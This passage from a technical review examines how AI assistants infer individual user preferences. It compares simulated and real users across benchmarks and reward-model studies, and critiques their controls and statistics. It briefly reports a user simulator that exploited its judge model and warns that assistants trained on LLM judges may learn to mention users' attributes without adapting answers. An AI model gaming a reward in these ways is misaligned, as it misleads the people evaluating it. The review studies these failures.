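For unseen people, only the drop with a random history is clearly different from zero. The 95 per cent interval for a similar person's history runs from −1.1 to 2.2 points, so a small benefit is possible. The model seems to have learned roughly which subjects a new person writes about, but there was no clear sign that it learned anything more specific to that person.

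The larger advantage for people seen in training may come partly from the model recognising them. In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues replaced each person's history with that of a similar person, keeping the same replacement throughout training. Accuracy was 78.9 per cent, almost as high as with the person's own history, and it fell to 76.1 per cent when the researchers then supplied the right one. A wrong history can still identify a person if it is always the same one. The model may instead have learned from the other person's articles, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

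With simulated users, an evaluator can build a much better control by replacing Ruth's choices between sample replies with those of a formal writer who asks the same questions but wants 500-word answers. If the length of the system's answers then changed in the right direction, neither topic nor tone could explain the change. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of shopping decisions, controls for a simpler difference by matching the length of the borrowed history to that of the original.

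*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher swap on agents that carry out tasks on websites. These agents had no special training on the users, so the results show what language models can do without it. Each of the ten simulated people has twelve preferences, such as travelling by car. An agent asked how long it takes to get from one university to another has to work out from the person's past browsing that they drive.

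Across 480 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, the best of six models, succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time without the user's history, 15.6 per cent with it, and 82.9 per cent when told the relevant preference. With the history of someone whose preferences strongly conflicted with the user's, it succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time, so the improvement depended on whose history it had. But because this comparison used people with opposing preferences, it cannot show whether the model had learned the user's own preferences or would have done as well with the history of someone roughly similar.

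The figure of 15.6 per cent is also a poor measure of how well Gemini infers preferences. A search program first selects two past browsing sessions, which include the right one 72 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano, a small model, then reads those sessions and describes the preference, whichever model acts on it. Two people who inspected a sample of raw sessions identified the preference 86 per cent of the time, so the sessions usually contained enough evidence. Even when Gemini's actions fitted the right preference, it completed only 47 per cent of the tasks. A stronger model reading the sessions might do much better, and all six models are older than the best current ones.

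Gemini's success rate fell from 22.9 per cent on tasks with one preference to 8.3 per cent on tasks with two. Two independent requirements, each met 23 per cent of the time, would both be met only about 5 per cent of the time. The drop alone therefore doesn't establish that combining preferences is a separate problem, although Shin and colleagues interpret it as a difficulty in combining them.

### Adding evidence and reversing it

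An assistant that infers preferences should improve as it learns more about the user. Routing in *APM* improved from 1.52 wins per loss with one prompt to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. A policy that recognises the user's group and applies that group's average preferences can produce the same rise, because more text makes the group easier to recognise.

The strategies differ in how far their error falls as the user makes more choices. For Ruth, the group-average policy's output stays 300 words too long however many choices she makes. A matcher's output improves only until it is 100 words too short. The error keeps shrinking under individual inference, and if each choice is equally informative, it roughly halves whenever the number of choices quadruples. The evaluator should plot training users and users with new preferences separately, because a matcher's error also approaches zero for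 training users.

Reversing the evidence tests more directly whether the system interprets it correctly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small reward models. These models take four of a simulated user's earlier choices and predict which of two answers that user will prefer. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the earlier choices and left the text unchanged. They kept only cases in which the new labels implied the opposite prediction, so a model that interpreted the labels correctly should have reversed its prediction every time.

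When the labels on a user's earlier choices were reversed, the models changed only 14 per cent of the predictions they had originally got right. They had not ignored the earlier choices, since adding them on a dataset with two types of user raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent. However, accuracy on the test data was only 53 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. A wrong-user control might miss this failure, because swapping in another user's whole history changes the text as well as the labels. Reversing the labels also avoids the mismatched topics that Romanova and colleagues identified as a problem.

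Wang, Zhao and colleagues' remedy is test-time training, which adjusts some of the network's weights for each user. For every earlier choice, it applies the update

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}.$$

Here $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ are the network's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a direction linked to higher predicted reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update. The models changed 78 per cent of their predictions after the reversal.

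The update rule guarantees that the labels have an effect, which explains some of this success. In the simplified one-block network that the researchers analyse, reversing every label changes the score difference from $m + d$ to $m - d$, where $m$ is the starting difference and $d$ is the effect of the user's evidence. The prediction therefore changes only if $d$ is larger in magnitude than $m$.

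Accuracy on the two-type dataset rose from 53 to 75 per cent, but both types had appeared in training. A second dataset, PersonalLLM, is a better test in principle because it adds 20 new simulated users to the 100 from training. With the same model, the method raised accuracy on this dataset from 51 to 61 per cent, but that figure combines 1,000 test cases from training users with 1,000 from new users. Accuracy of 72.5 per cent on training users and 50 per cent, which is chance, on new users would produce the same result. The reversal test is therefore better evidence of individual inference than the PersonalLLM accuracy.

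In a real conversation, new evidence can also contradict old evidence because the user's preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates months of conversation in which a life event changes a preference without the user restating it. One answer option fits the old preference, so choosing it shows a failure to update. All 25 frontier models tested sometimes made this mistake. Models can also miss explicit changes. In 600 test dialogues from *When Context Changes* (2026), the old value appeared far from the final question. The answers gave the current value in 396 cases and the old one in 82.

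If every simulated user's preferences changed during a test, an assistant that switched at the slightest hint would have an advantage. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore keeps preferences fixed for about 10 per cent of its simulated users. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes lasting changes from exceptions. If someone who likes detail asks for one short answer because they are in a hurry, the assistant should comply without revising its estimate of what they usually want.

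### Changing the order of the evidence

If a user's preference is fixed, shuffling independent cues should leave the assistant's answer unchanged. In the population where 30 per cent of users want detail and each cue is right 60 per cent of the time, three cues for "short" and three for "detailed" cancel out in any order, so the posterior probability that the user wants detail is still 0.30.

The test is unfair if preferences can change. Suppose the program has a 10 per cent chance of redrawing the user's preference from the population before each new cue. The posterior is then 0.38 if the "detailed" cues came last and 0.24 if they came first. An assistant trained on such users should be sensitive to the order of the cues.

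Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for the match between current and expected later beliefs that Bayes' rule requires. On data whose order doesn't matter, the forecast after $n$ observations must be the same for the next one as for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n}).$$

To test an assistant for the martingale property, an evaluator could ask it how likely a user is to choose the longer of two replies. The assistant would then invent the user's next ten choices and answer again, and the evaluator would repeat this many times. The average of the later forecasts should equal the first one because the invented choices contain no new information about the user, and a model that violates this rule is treating them as evidence.

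Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, let them generate more, and compared the results with those of an exact Bayesian model. They checked whether the average drifted as the generated series grew longer, and whether the relationships between earlier and later values stayed the same. They also measured the spread between generated series, which should shrink at a known rate as the model receives more real data.

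Given 50 real coin flips, most models passed the first two tests when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model showed clear violations in at least some settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. On the third test, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data.

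These models are several generations old, and long generated series are a hard test because errors build up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and therefore concentrate on fairly short series.

Passing order and martingale tests would not show that an assistant infers anything. A population-average policy that always puts the probability of "detailed" at 0.30 satisfies the martingale property exactly and gives the same answer in every order. Group-average policies and matchers can also pass. These tests detect inconsistent updating, so an evaluator has to combine them with a test that requires the assistant's estimate to change.

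Failing the test does not show that a model is far from Bayesian either. Transformers encode the position of each word, so the same evidence in a different order is a different input. A model may be Bayesian only in expectation, meaning that its forecasts are right when averaged over the possible orders but not for each order. Suppose the correct probability is 0.50 and the model gives 0.45 for one order and 0.55 for the other. The average of the two forecasts is exactly right, and each forecast adds only 0.007 bits of log-loss.

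This defence works better for predictions than for actions. If an assistant writes at length whenever the probability of "detailed" is above 0.50, those two orders lead to different answers for the same user. A developer could average the model's forecasts over several shuffled copies of the evidence. That is feasible for a list of separate choices, but shuffling a conversation would change its meaning.

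## How far simulated users differ from real ones

A real person can want something that no simulated user wanted, as Ruth does. They can also want something ordinary but show it in a way that no simulated user did. Even a Bayes-optimal assistant then misreads the evidence, because its assumptions about behaviour come from the simulator.

### One wrong number

Suppose that, in the population where 30 per cent of users want detail, real and simulated users differ only in how often each cue points to the user's preference. In the simulator it does so 90 per cent of the time, because the prompt tells simulated users to act on their preference. With real people it does so 60 per cent of the time.

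A single cue about whether a user wants a brief or detailed answer is right 90 per cent of the time in simulation, but only 60 per cent of the time with people. After one cue for "detailed", an assistant that is Bayes-optimal for the simulator gives "detailed" a probability of 0.79, when the correct figure for people is 0.39. It therefore writes at length for people who mostly wanted a short answer. Overall, it does worse with people than a population-average policy of answering everyone briefly, which would be right 70 per cent of the time. After three cues for "detailed", the assistant is 99.7 per cent sure, but only 59 per cent of such people want detail.

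Overconfidence also makes the assistant less likely to ask questions. If both real and simulated users' replies are again right 80 per cent of the time, then after one cue for "detailed" the assistant would expect asking to raise its accuracy by less than 0.01. Asking would actually raise its accuracy with these people from 0.39 to 0.80.

Testing on held-out simulated users would not reveal the error, because their cues are also right 90 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but such gaps do occur. In Qiu and colleagues' flight experiment, for example, people often chose against their stated preferences.

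### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a language model usually plays a customer with an assigned goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and an AI agent has to carry it out. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer instead. They divided the Americans by age and dialect and recruited about 40 people for nearly every group. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

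The agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, it succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. These figures cannot be compared with the human results, which come from 18 tasks that the researchers chose to cover every level of difficulty. On those 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time with simulated customers and 45.2 per cent with Americans.

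That small average gap combines larger errors in both directions. On the three hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may well succeed on the sixth.

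An AI agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and human results, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were not significant. A simulator that is a tolerable stand-in for one group can therefore be a poor one for another.

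Simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions, which makes their behaviour a less reliable guide to their goal. But they were acting out someone else's goal, and customers pursuing their own might take more care.

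*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0 per cent of its turns were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might give a first name and wait to be asked for more. An assistant trained with such customers gets little practice at inferring what a user hasn't said.

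More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and prompting did not easily fix the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings brought some behaviours closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent has success rates of 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when three newer models play the customer. Its reported success rate with human customers is 63.6 per cent, the same figure that Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, its stronger agent explains part of the wider gap between simulated and human customers.

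### When the task is to infer a preference

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested methods for inferring preferences, whereas customer service tests whether an agent can find out facts. In their task, a system summarises an article, and the user edits the summary to suit an assigned audience, such as children watching TV. One method shows the system the user's last five edits as examples. Another keeps a written list of the user's preferences and updates it after each edit. A baseline ignores the edits.

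With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. But the 13 real users who tried the example method had no significant improvement between the first summary and the tenth. The eight who used the written list did, but they seemed to have just deleted sentences, so the researchers hesitate to credit the method.

The human study is small. The researchers recruited 76 people and analysed 30, after some dropped out and others rushed or left the first summary unchanged. The statistical tests also differ, since the simulation compares methods with the baseline and the human study compares early summaries with late ones.

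The edits differ more clearly. For the children's audience, texts averaged 157.3 tokens when GPT-4o edited them and 87.6 when people did. A system trained on GPT-4o's edits would learn to write almost twice as much for children as people thought suitable. Even a correct inference could fail to help. The system noted that one person had shortened a summary significantly, but later summaries got no shorter because the note did not record the lengths.

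Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared seven simulation methods with 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from job applications to mental health. Six of the methods prompt a general model to play either "a human user" or a persona written for the task. The seventh, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. The table shows how much text each method produced and how far its behaviour was from that of real users, where 0 is a perfect match.

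| Simulated user | Words per conversation | Distance in personal disclosure | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

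Adding a persona made personal disclosure less realistic in all three general models, probably because the models recite the persona. Developers often use personas to give simulated users their hidden preferences, so an assistant trained this way may learn to wait for users to announce their preferences in a way real people don't. UserLM came closest to real users overall, but it had some advantage because its training data and part of the comparison set come from the same collection of chats.

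These distances compare how often behaviours occur, without linking them to what each user wanted, and an AI system needs that link to infer preferences. A simulator could match every frequency and still pair the behaviours with the wrong preferences.

### Training with one kind of user and testing with another

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, changed only how much of a simulated user's reply reached the agent. They replaced each sentence, with a fixed probability, with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user kept the same goal and knowledge, and had no information about what the agent had missed. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of a small 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Masked" means that each sentence had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced.

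| Training | Retail, full replies | Retail, masked | Booking, full replies | Booking, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Standard, masked replies | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| New method, masked replies | 51.0 | 42.7 | 87.1 | 81.5 |

A perfect learner would serve masked users best after training with them. Standard training with masked users produced no gain beyond the variation between runs, so here the learning seems to have limited the agent more than the mismatch did. Results from the new method, STAGPO, support this, at least on the booking tasks. Standard training gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. STAGPO has the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap, and compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation.

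Asking more often did not make up for the masked information. On the booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a masked turn, but success changed by less than two points. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues returned to turns where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. A single request to repeat the detail recovered 41 per cent of the gain from restoring the full reply, or 25 per cent in the cases that passed a check. Asking whenever anything was masked recovered only 12 per cent.

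The marker shows the agent that something is missing, which makes this easier than real life, where people leave out details without any such sign. The missing details were also facts, such as a date or the size of a party, so the experiment provides little evidence about inferring tastes.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in five simulated environments with Qwen3-32B playing the user, then tested them in eight with GPT-4o playing the user. In a travel task with hidden preferences, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.14 before training to 0.51. In a guessing game not used in training, it rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Some of the skill therefore carries over to a different simulator, but both simulators are cooperative language models that follow the same rules.

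Five doctoral students in computer science played the user in two of the games. In one, a guessing game, the agent has to identify what the user is thinking of. Each trained agent solved 32 of 41 cases with the students. When GPT-4o played the user, the smaller agent had solved 25 and the larger one 23.

The agents did better with the students than with GPT-4o as the simulated user, but the students also gave them more information. GPT-4o typically answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the students sometimes added hints, for example that an event had happened in the past but not long ago. Such a hint can carry far more information than a yes or no, which carries at most one bit. Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary and interpret the hints as a sign that people treat the agent as a collaborator. They may be right, but the test doesn't show what training contributed, because no untrained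 model played with the same students. A cleaner test would include an untrained model and limit the students to the simulator's three answers.

### Making simulators more like people

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a simulator by rewarding it for passing as a particular person. A judge model sees the person's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates which is real. The reward rises with how convincing the generated reply is, up to a cap. Human judges later mistook the generated reply for the real one 57 per cent of the time in chats and 50 per cent on Reddit.

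A score above 50 per cent means the imitation seemed more human than the original. The cap exists because early versions exploited the judge in this way. A simulator can pass such a test and still link preferences to behaviour incorrectly. In the running example, each message would look normal whether cues were right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The results concern the simulator, not an assistant trained with it.

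Phan and colleagues trained their simulator partly on people's reports of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answers. They also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding a criterion or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on each of the nine simulators that had not been used to train either group. This shows robustness across simulators, but doesn't establish it with real people.

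*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses real conversation logs to give the simulator a hidden evaluation of each answer, which serves as the reward in place of an outside judge's grade. The paper reports that this method produces better assistants than prompted simulators do, with less than half the computation.

The best evidence that realistic simulators help real users comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a model role-playing as a user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1 per cent.

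Better inference is one possible explanation. The judges who set the reward knew the simulated user's goal and the assistant did not, so training rewarded the assistant for working it out. On a benchmark of real requests, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, where much depends on what the user wants. But compared with the original, the assistant improved most in neutrality, specific detail and clarity, which nearly everyone likes, and did not change significantly in following requests about length and format. An assistant that had only become better at giving users what they like on average could show the same pattern. Suh and colleagues did not run a wrong-user control, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

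A more realistic simulator can produce an assistant that people prefer, but none of these experiments shows that it improves the assistant's inference about individuals. FSPO succeeded with people after training only on synthetic users, but that result doesn't show this either.

A developer who doesn't know how reliable real cues are can at least train on more than one figure. Suppose half the simulated users give cues that are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half give cues that are right 60 per cent of the time. After one cue for "detailed", the Bayes-optimal assistant's probability that the user wants a detailed answer is 0.56 instead of 0.79. It still leans towards a long answer, but asking is now worth 0.24 instead of less than 0.01, so it has a reason to check with the user first.

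## Evidence from real people's preferences

Developers of simulated users decide how much the users' preferences differ and how clearly their behaviour reveals those preferences. Both factors limit what an assistant can gain from inference, and nobody sets them for real people. Data on real preferences help to estimate how much there is to infer, but they can't show whether training on simulated users teaches inference.

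### How often people agree with themselves

People don't always repeat their own choices, which limits how well any system can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was 74 per cent when their first preference was strong and 59 per cent when it was slight.

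If each person has a fixed preference within every pair and reports it correctly with probability $p$, two reports agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. A system that identified every preference correctly would therefore predict only about 80 per cent of recorded choices. With so few repeats, the true maximum accuracy could plausibly be between 70 and 88 per cent.

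Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how consistent people's preferences were within a single sitting. Participants talked to four models, rated each conversation and then ranked all four. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4o, given the same conversations and a profile of the person, picked the person's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may be individual taste that the profile doesn't capture, and some may be GPT-4o misjudging what people like in general.

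### A reward with a shared part and a personal part

Two public datasets record who preferred which answer. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used both to separate what people share from what is particular to each of them. Their method gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the following reward for user $u$:

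$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the question and answer. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the embedding space, and one column might reward detail. The weights $\bar w$ represent how much the population values each column, and $\delta_u$ is how far this user's weights differ from the population's. Weights can be negative, so a quality that raises an answer's score for one user can lower it for another. Training adjusts $V$, $\bar w$ and every $\delta_u$ together until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero gives a reward that scores answers the same way for everyone.

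The researchers first checked that the method can find known personal preferences. They created 60 artificial users, each with a different mix of likes and dislikes, who all judged the same answers. On average, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than the direction of another user chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same comparison showed a difference of about zero.

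The shared part did work on real people, raising accuracy on Community Alignment from the existing reward model's 64 per cent to 67 per cent. Switching off the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal terms still contributed nothing without the penalty that keeps them small, or among just the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

In another test, closer to an assistant's situation with a new person, the researchers fitted the method to 140 people from Community Alignment, froze the shared part, and learned only $\delta_u$ for 60 other people.

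| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with the shared direction, % | Accuracy after adapting to the person, % |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Adapting never helped, and with five or ten comparisons it seems to have fitted noise. The shared direction was about as useful for these 60 people as for the people in the training data.

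Eldagla and colleagues also found errors behind some earlier, much better results. LoRe, a method published by Bose and colleagues in 2025, likewise gives each user personal weights on shared directions. Its released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A system could then identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. When both answers were formatted alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that this bug explains the higher accuracies published for LoRe. An accuracy of 98 per cent is suspicious in any case, because people don't repeat their own choices nearly that reliably.

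### Why the personal terms might have added nothing

People's choices vary more when the answers on offer vary more, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people differ little in which answers they prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Choices ranged widely in every country. Some of this spread is chance, because each person answered only 20 questions, and someone with no firm views could look traditional or secular by luck.

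Ordinary language models offer much less variety. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from a model, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security. PRISM's answers came from models sampled in the ordinary way and told to stay under 50 words. Ruth, who wants about 300 words, could not have shown that preference in PRISM. The result on PRISM therefore partly reflects the narrow range of answers people could choose from.

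This explanation works less well for Community Alignment. A model was told to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", so people had more distinct options. A shortage of data is also less plausible, because the people in the main analysis had a median of 225 comparisons each, against about 15 in PRISM.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether 15 comparisons could ever be enough by adding an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings. They made one group of users favour a chosen direction and another group oppose it. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can detect a strong personal preference from 15 comparisons.

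However, the injected preference was very strong. It shifted each pair of answers by half the typical distance between two answers in the embedding space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two answers typically differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of that distance, so the injected signal was about 32 times larger. The method also only had to sort users into two types. The 60 artificial users were a harder test, and the method matched only about half of them to their own direction. Those users also never made mistakes, whereas real people seem to report the wrong preference about one time in five.

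Neither control can test whether real preferences take a form that the method would miss, because both used preferences planted as directions in the same space that the method searches. The embeddings come from a reward model that scores answers without information about who is asking, and they may lack details that matter only to some people. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that they found no reliable benefit from personal terms with this representation, this kind of model and these data.

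### A less restrictive method, tested on the same people

*PRISM-X* provides a check that doesn't depend on fixed embeddings. Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to fine-tune two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned ten extra input vectors for each person, based partly on that person's own ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one with a written description of them in its prompt.

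| Model | Chosen as best first answer, % | Rating out of 100, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal vectors | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0 | – |
| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Pooled data added 4.3 points to the rating, and personal data added about 1.5. So about three quarters of the improvement came from learning what these people like in general, including longer answers. The two fine-tuned versions wrote first answers of similar length, so length probably doesn't explain the remaining quarter. Outdated preferences are unlikely to explain the small gain from personal data, because 92 per cent of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still applied.

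*PRISM-X* shows how much a win rate such as FSPO's 70 per cent with people could fall once the comparison includes a model trained on pooled preferences. But the personalized model looked up each person by an identifier and retrieved vectors it had already learned, so the result measures how much a person's past ratings help, not whether an assistant can infer preferences during a conversation.

In contrast, FSPO predicted people's choices on PRISM 21 percentage points more accurately than a model trained on pooled preferences. FSPO's training changes the language model's own weights, so it could capture preferences that a direction in a fixed space misses. But so large a gain is hard to reconcile with the small one in *PRISM-X*, and FSPO's accuracy of 82.8 per cent is around the rough ceiling set by people's own inconsistency. Repeating the test with a wrong-user control would help explain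 the difference. The repeat should also exclude every turn of the conversation being tested from the history, because after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, every answer comes from the model that the person rated highest, so later turns can reveal the earlier choice.

People can also differ in ways that don't affect which answer suits them. For example, some give high marks to everything, and others spread their marks widely. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) modelled how each PRISM participant used the rating scale, which reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from accounting for how generously each person rated overall. The share of answer pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3 per cent, because shifting or stretching someone's scale doesn't change the order of the answers. Modelling these differences would therefore not help an assistant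 choose a better answer.

### Do people rank models differently?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) are much more optimistic about how much there is to personalise. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For each of 115 users with at least 25 votes, they ranked up to 20 models from that user's votes and compared the ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. They measured the similarity as a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

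When Gârbacea and colleagues ranked models by Elo ratings, which move up or down a little after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. It was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

Few votes per person could produce much of this divergence even if everyone had the same preferences. Suppose that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of $s$, and that a user sees each model $n$ times. The user's own win rates then have a correlation with the true ones of roughly

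$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.25/n}}.$$

A user with 25 votes sees each of 20 models about 2.5 times. If $s$ is 15 percentage points, the expected correlation is 0.43 for that user and 0.59 for a user with 59 votes, the average in this group. The 15 points are only illustrative, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence of different tastes.

The figure of 0.04 is even less convincing. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry method is more sensitive to individual preferences, but both methods use the same votes and essentially the same formula for the chance that one model beats another. A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry estimates become unstable with so little data. For instance, if a model has only two votes and won both, its estimated strength has no upper limit. It would also be odd if active users' real preferences were almost unrelated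 to a ranking made from users' votes.

Their best evidence that the differences are more than noise is that they could predict them. They used the topics and writing style of each person's questions to predict Elo ratings for 18 users who were not in the training data, with 35 per cent less error than if they had assumed the average ratings. With Bradley–Terry, the reduction was 12 per cent. However, they chose their networks' designs by performance on the same 18 users, so the results would probably be worse for new people.

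Even a reliable prediction might not reflect taste. Someone who asks about programming and someone who asks about history may both want correct, clear answers but favour different models because the models differ in skill. An assistant that used only topic and writing style would be following a group-average policy. A better test would split each person's votes on similar questions into two halves and rank the models separately from each. If one half of a person's votes predicted the other half better than a different person's votes did, the difference between the two people would reflect individual preference.

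### When an assistant uses what it has inferred

An assistant can also infer something true about a person without giving them better answers as a result. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) separates three steps: inferring lasting facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which ones matter for a new question, and using them in the answer. Its data include 550 real conversations with 50 users.

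Three annotators checked the attributes that a Llama model had inferred about users from their conversations. The share they judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as inferring that someone "is learning French" from a single request for a translation. In other cases, the model treated the content of a task as information about the user. For example, it inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. Simulated users whose messages always reflect their persona give an assistant little practice at avoiding this mistake.

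Language models also had difficulty deciding which of a user's attributes were relevant to a question. The annotators thought that about 20 per cent of the attributes should affect the answer to a given question, while the models selected 40 to 60 per cent. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' judgements, they agreed with 61 per cent of that model's selections, up from 27 per cent.

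For the last step, five models received only attributes that the annotators had judged relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers equal to or worse than a generic answer. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so personalisation helped slightly overall. Language models acting as judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of these judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, while such mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators. An assistant trained on such a judge's ratings could learn to mention the user's attributes instead of adapting the answer to them.

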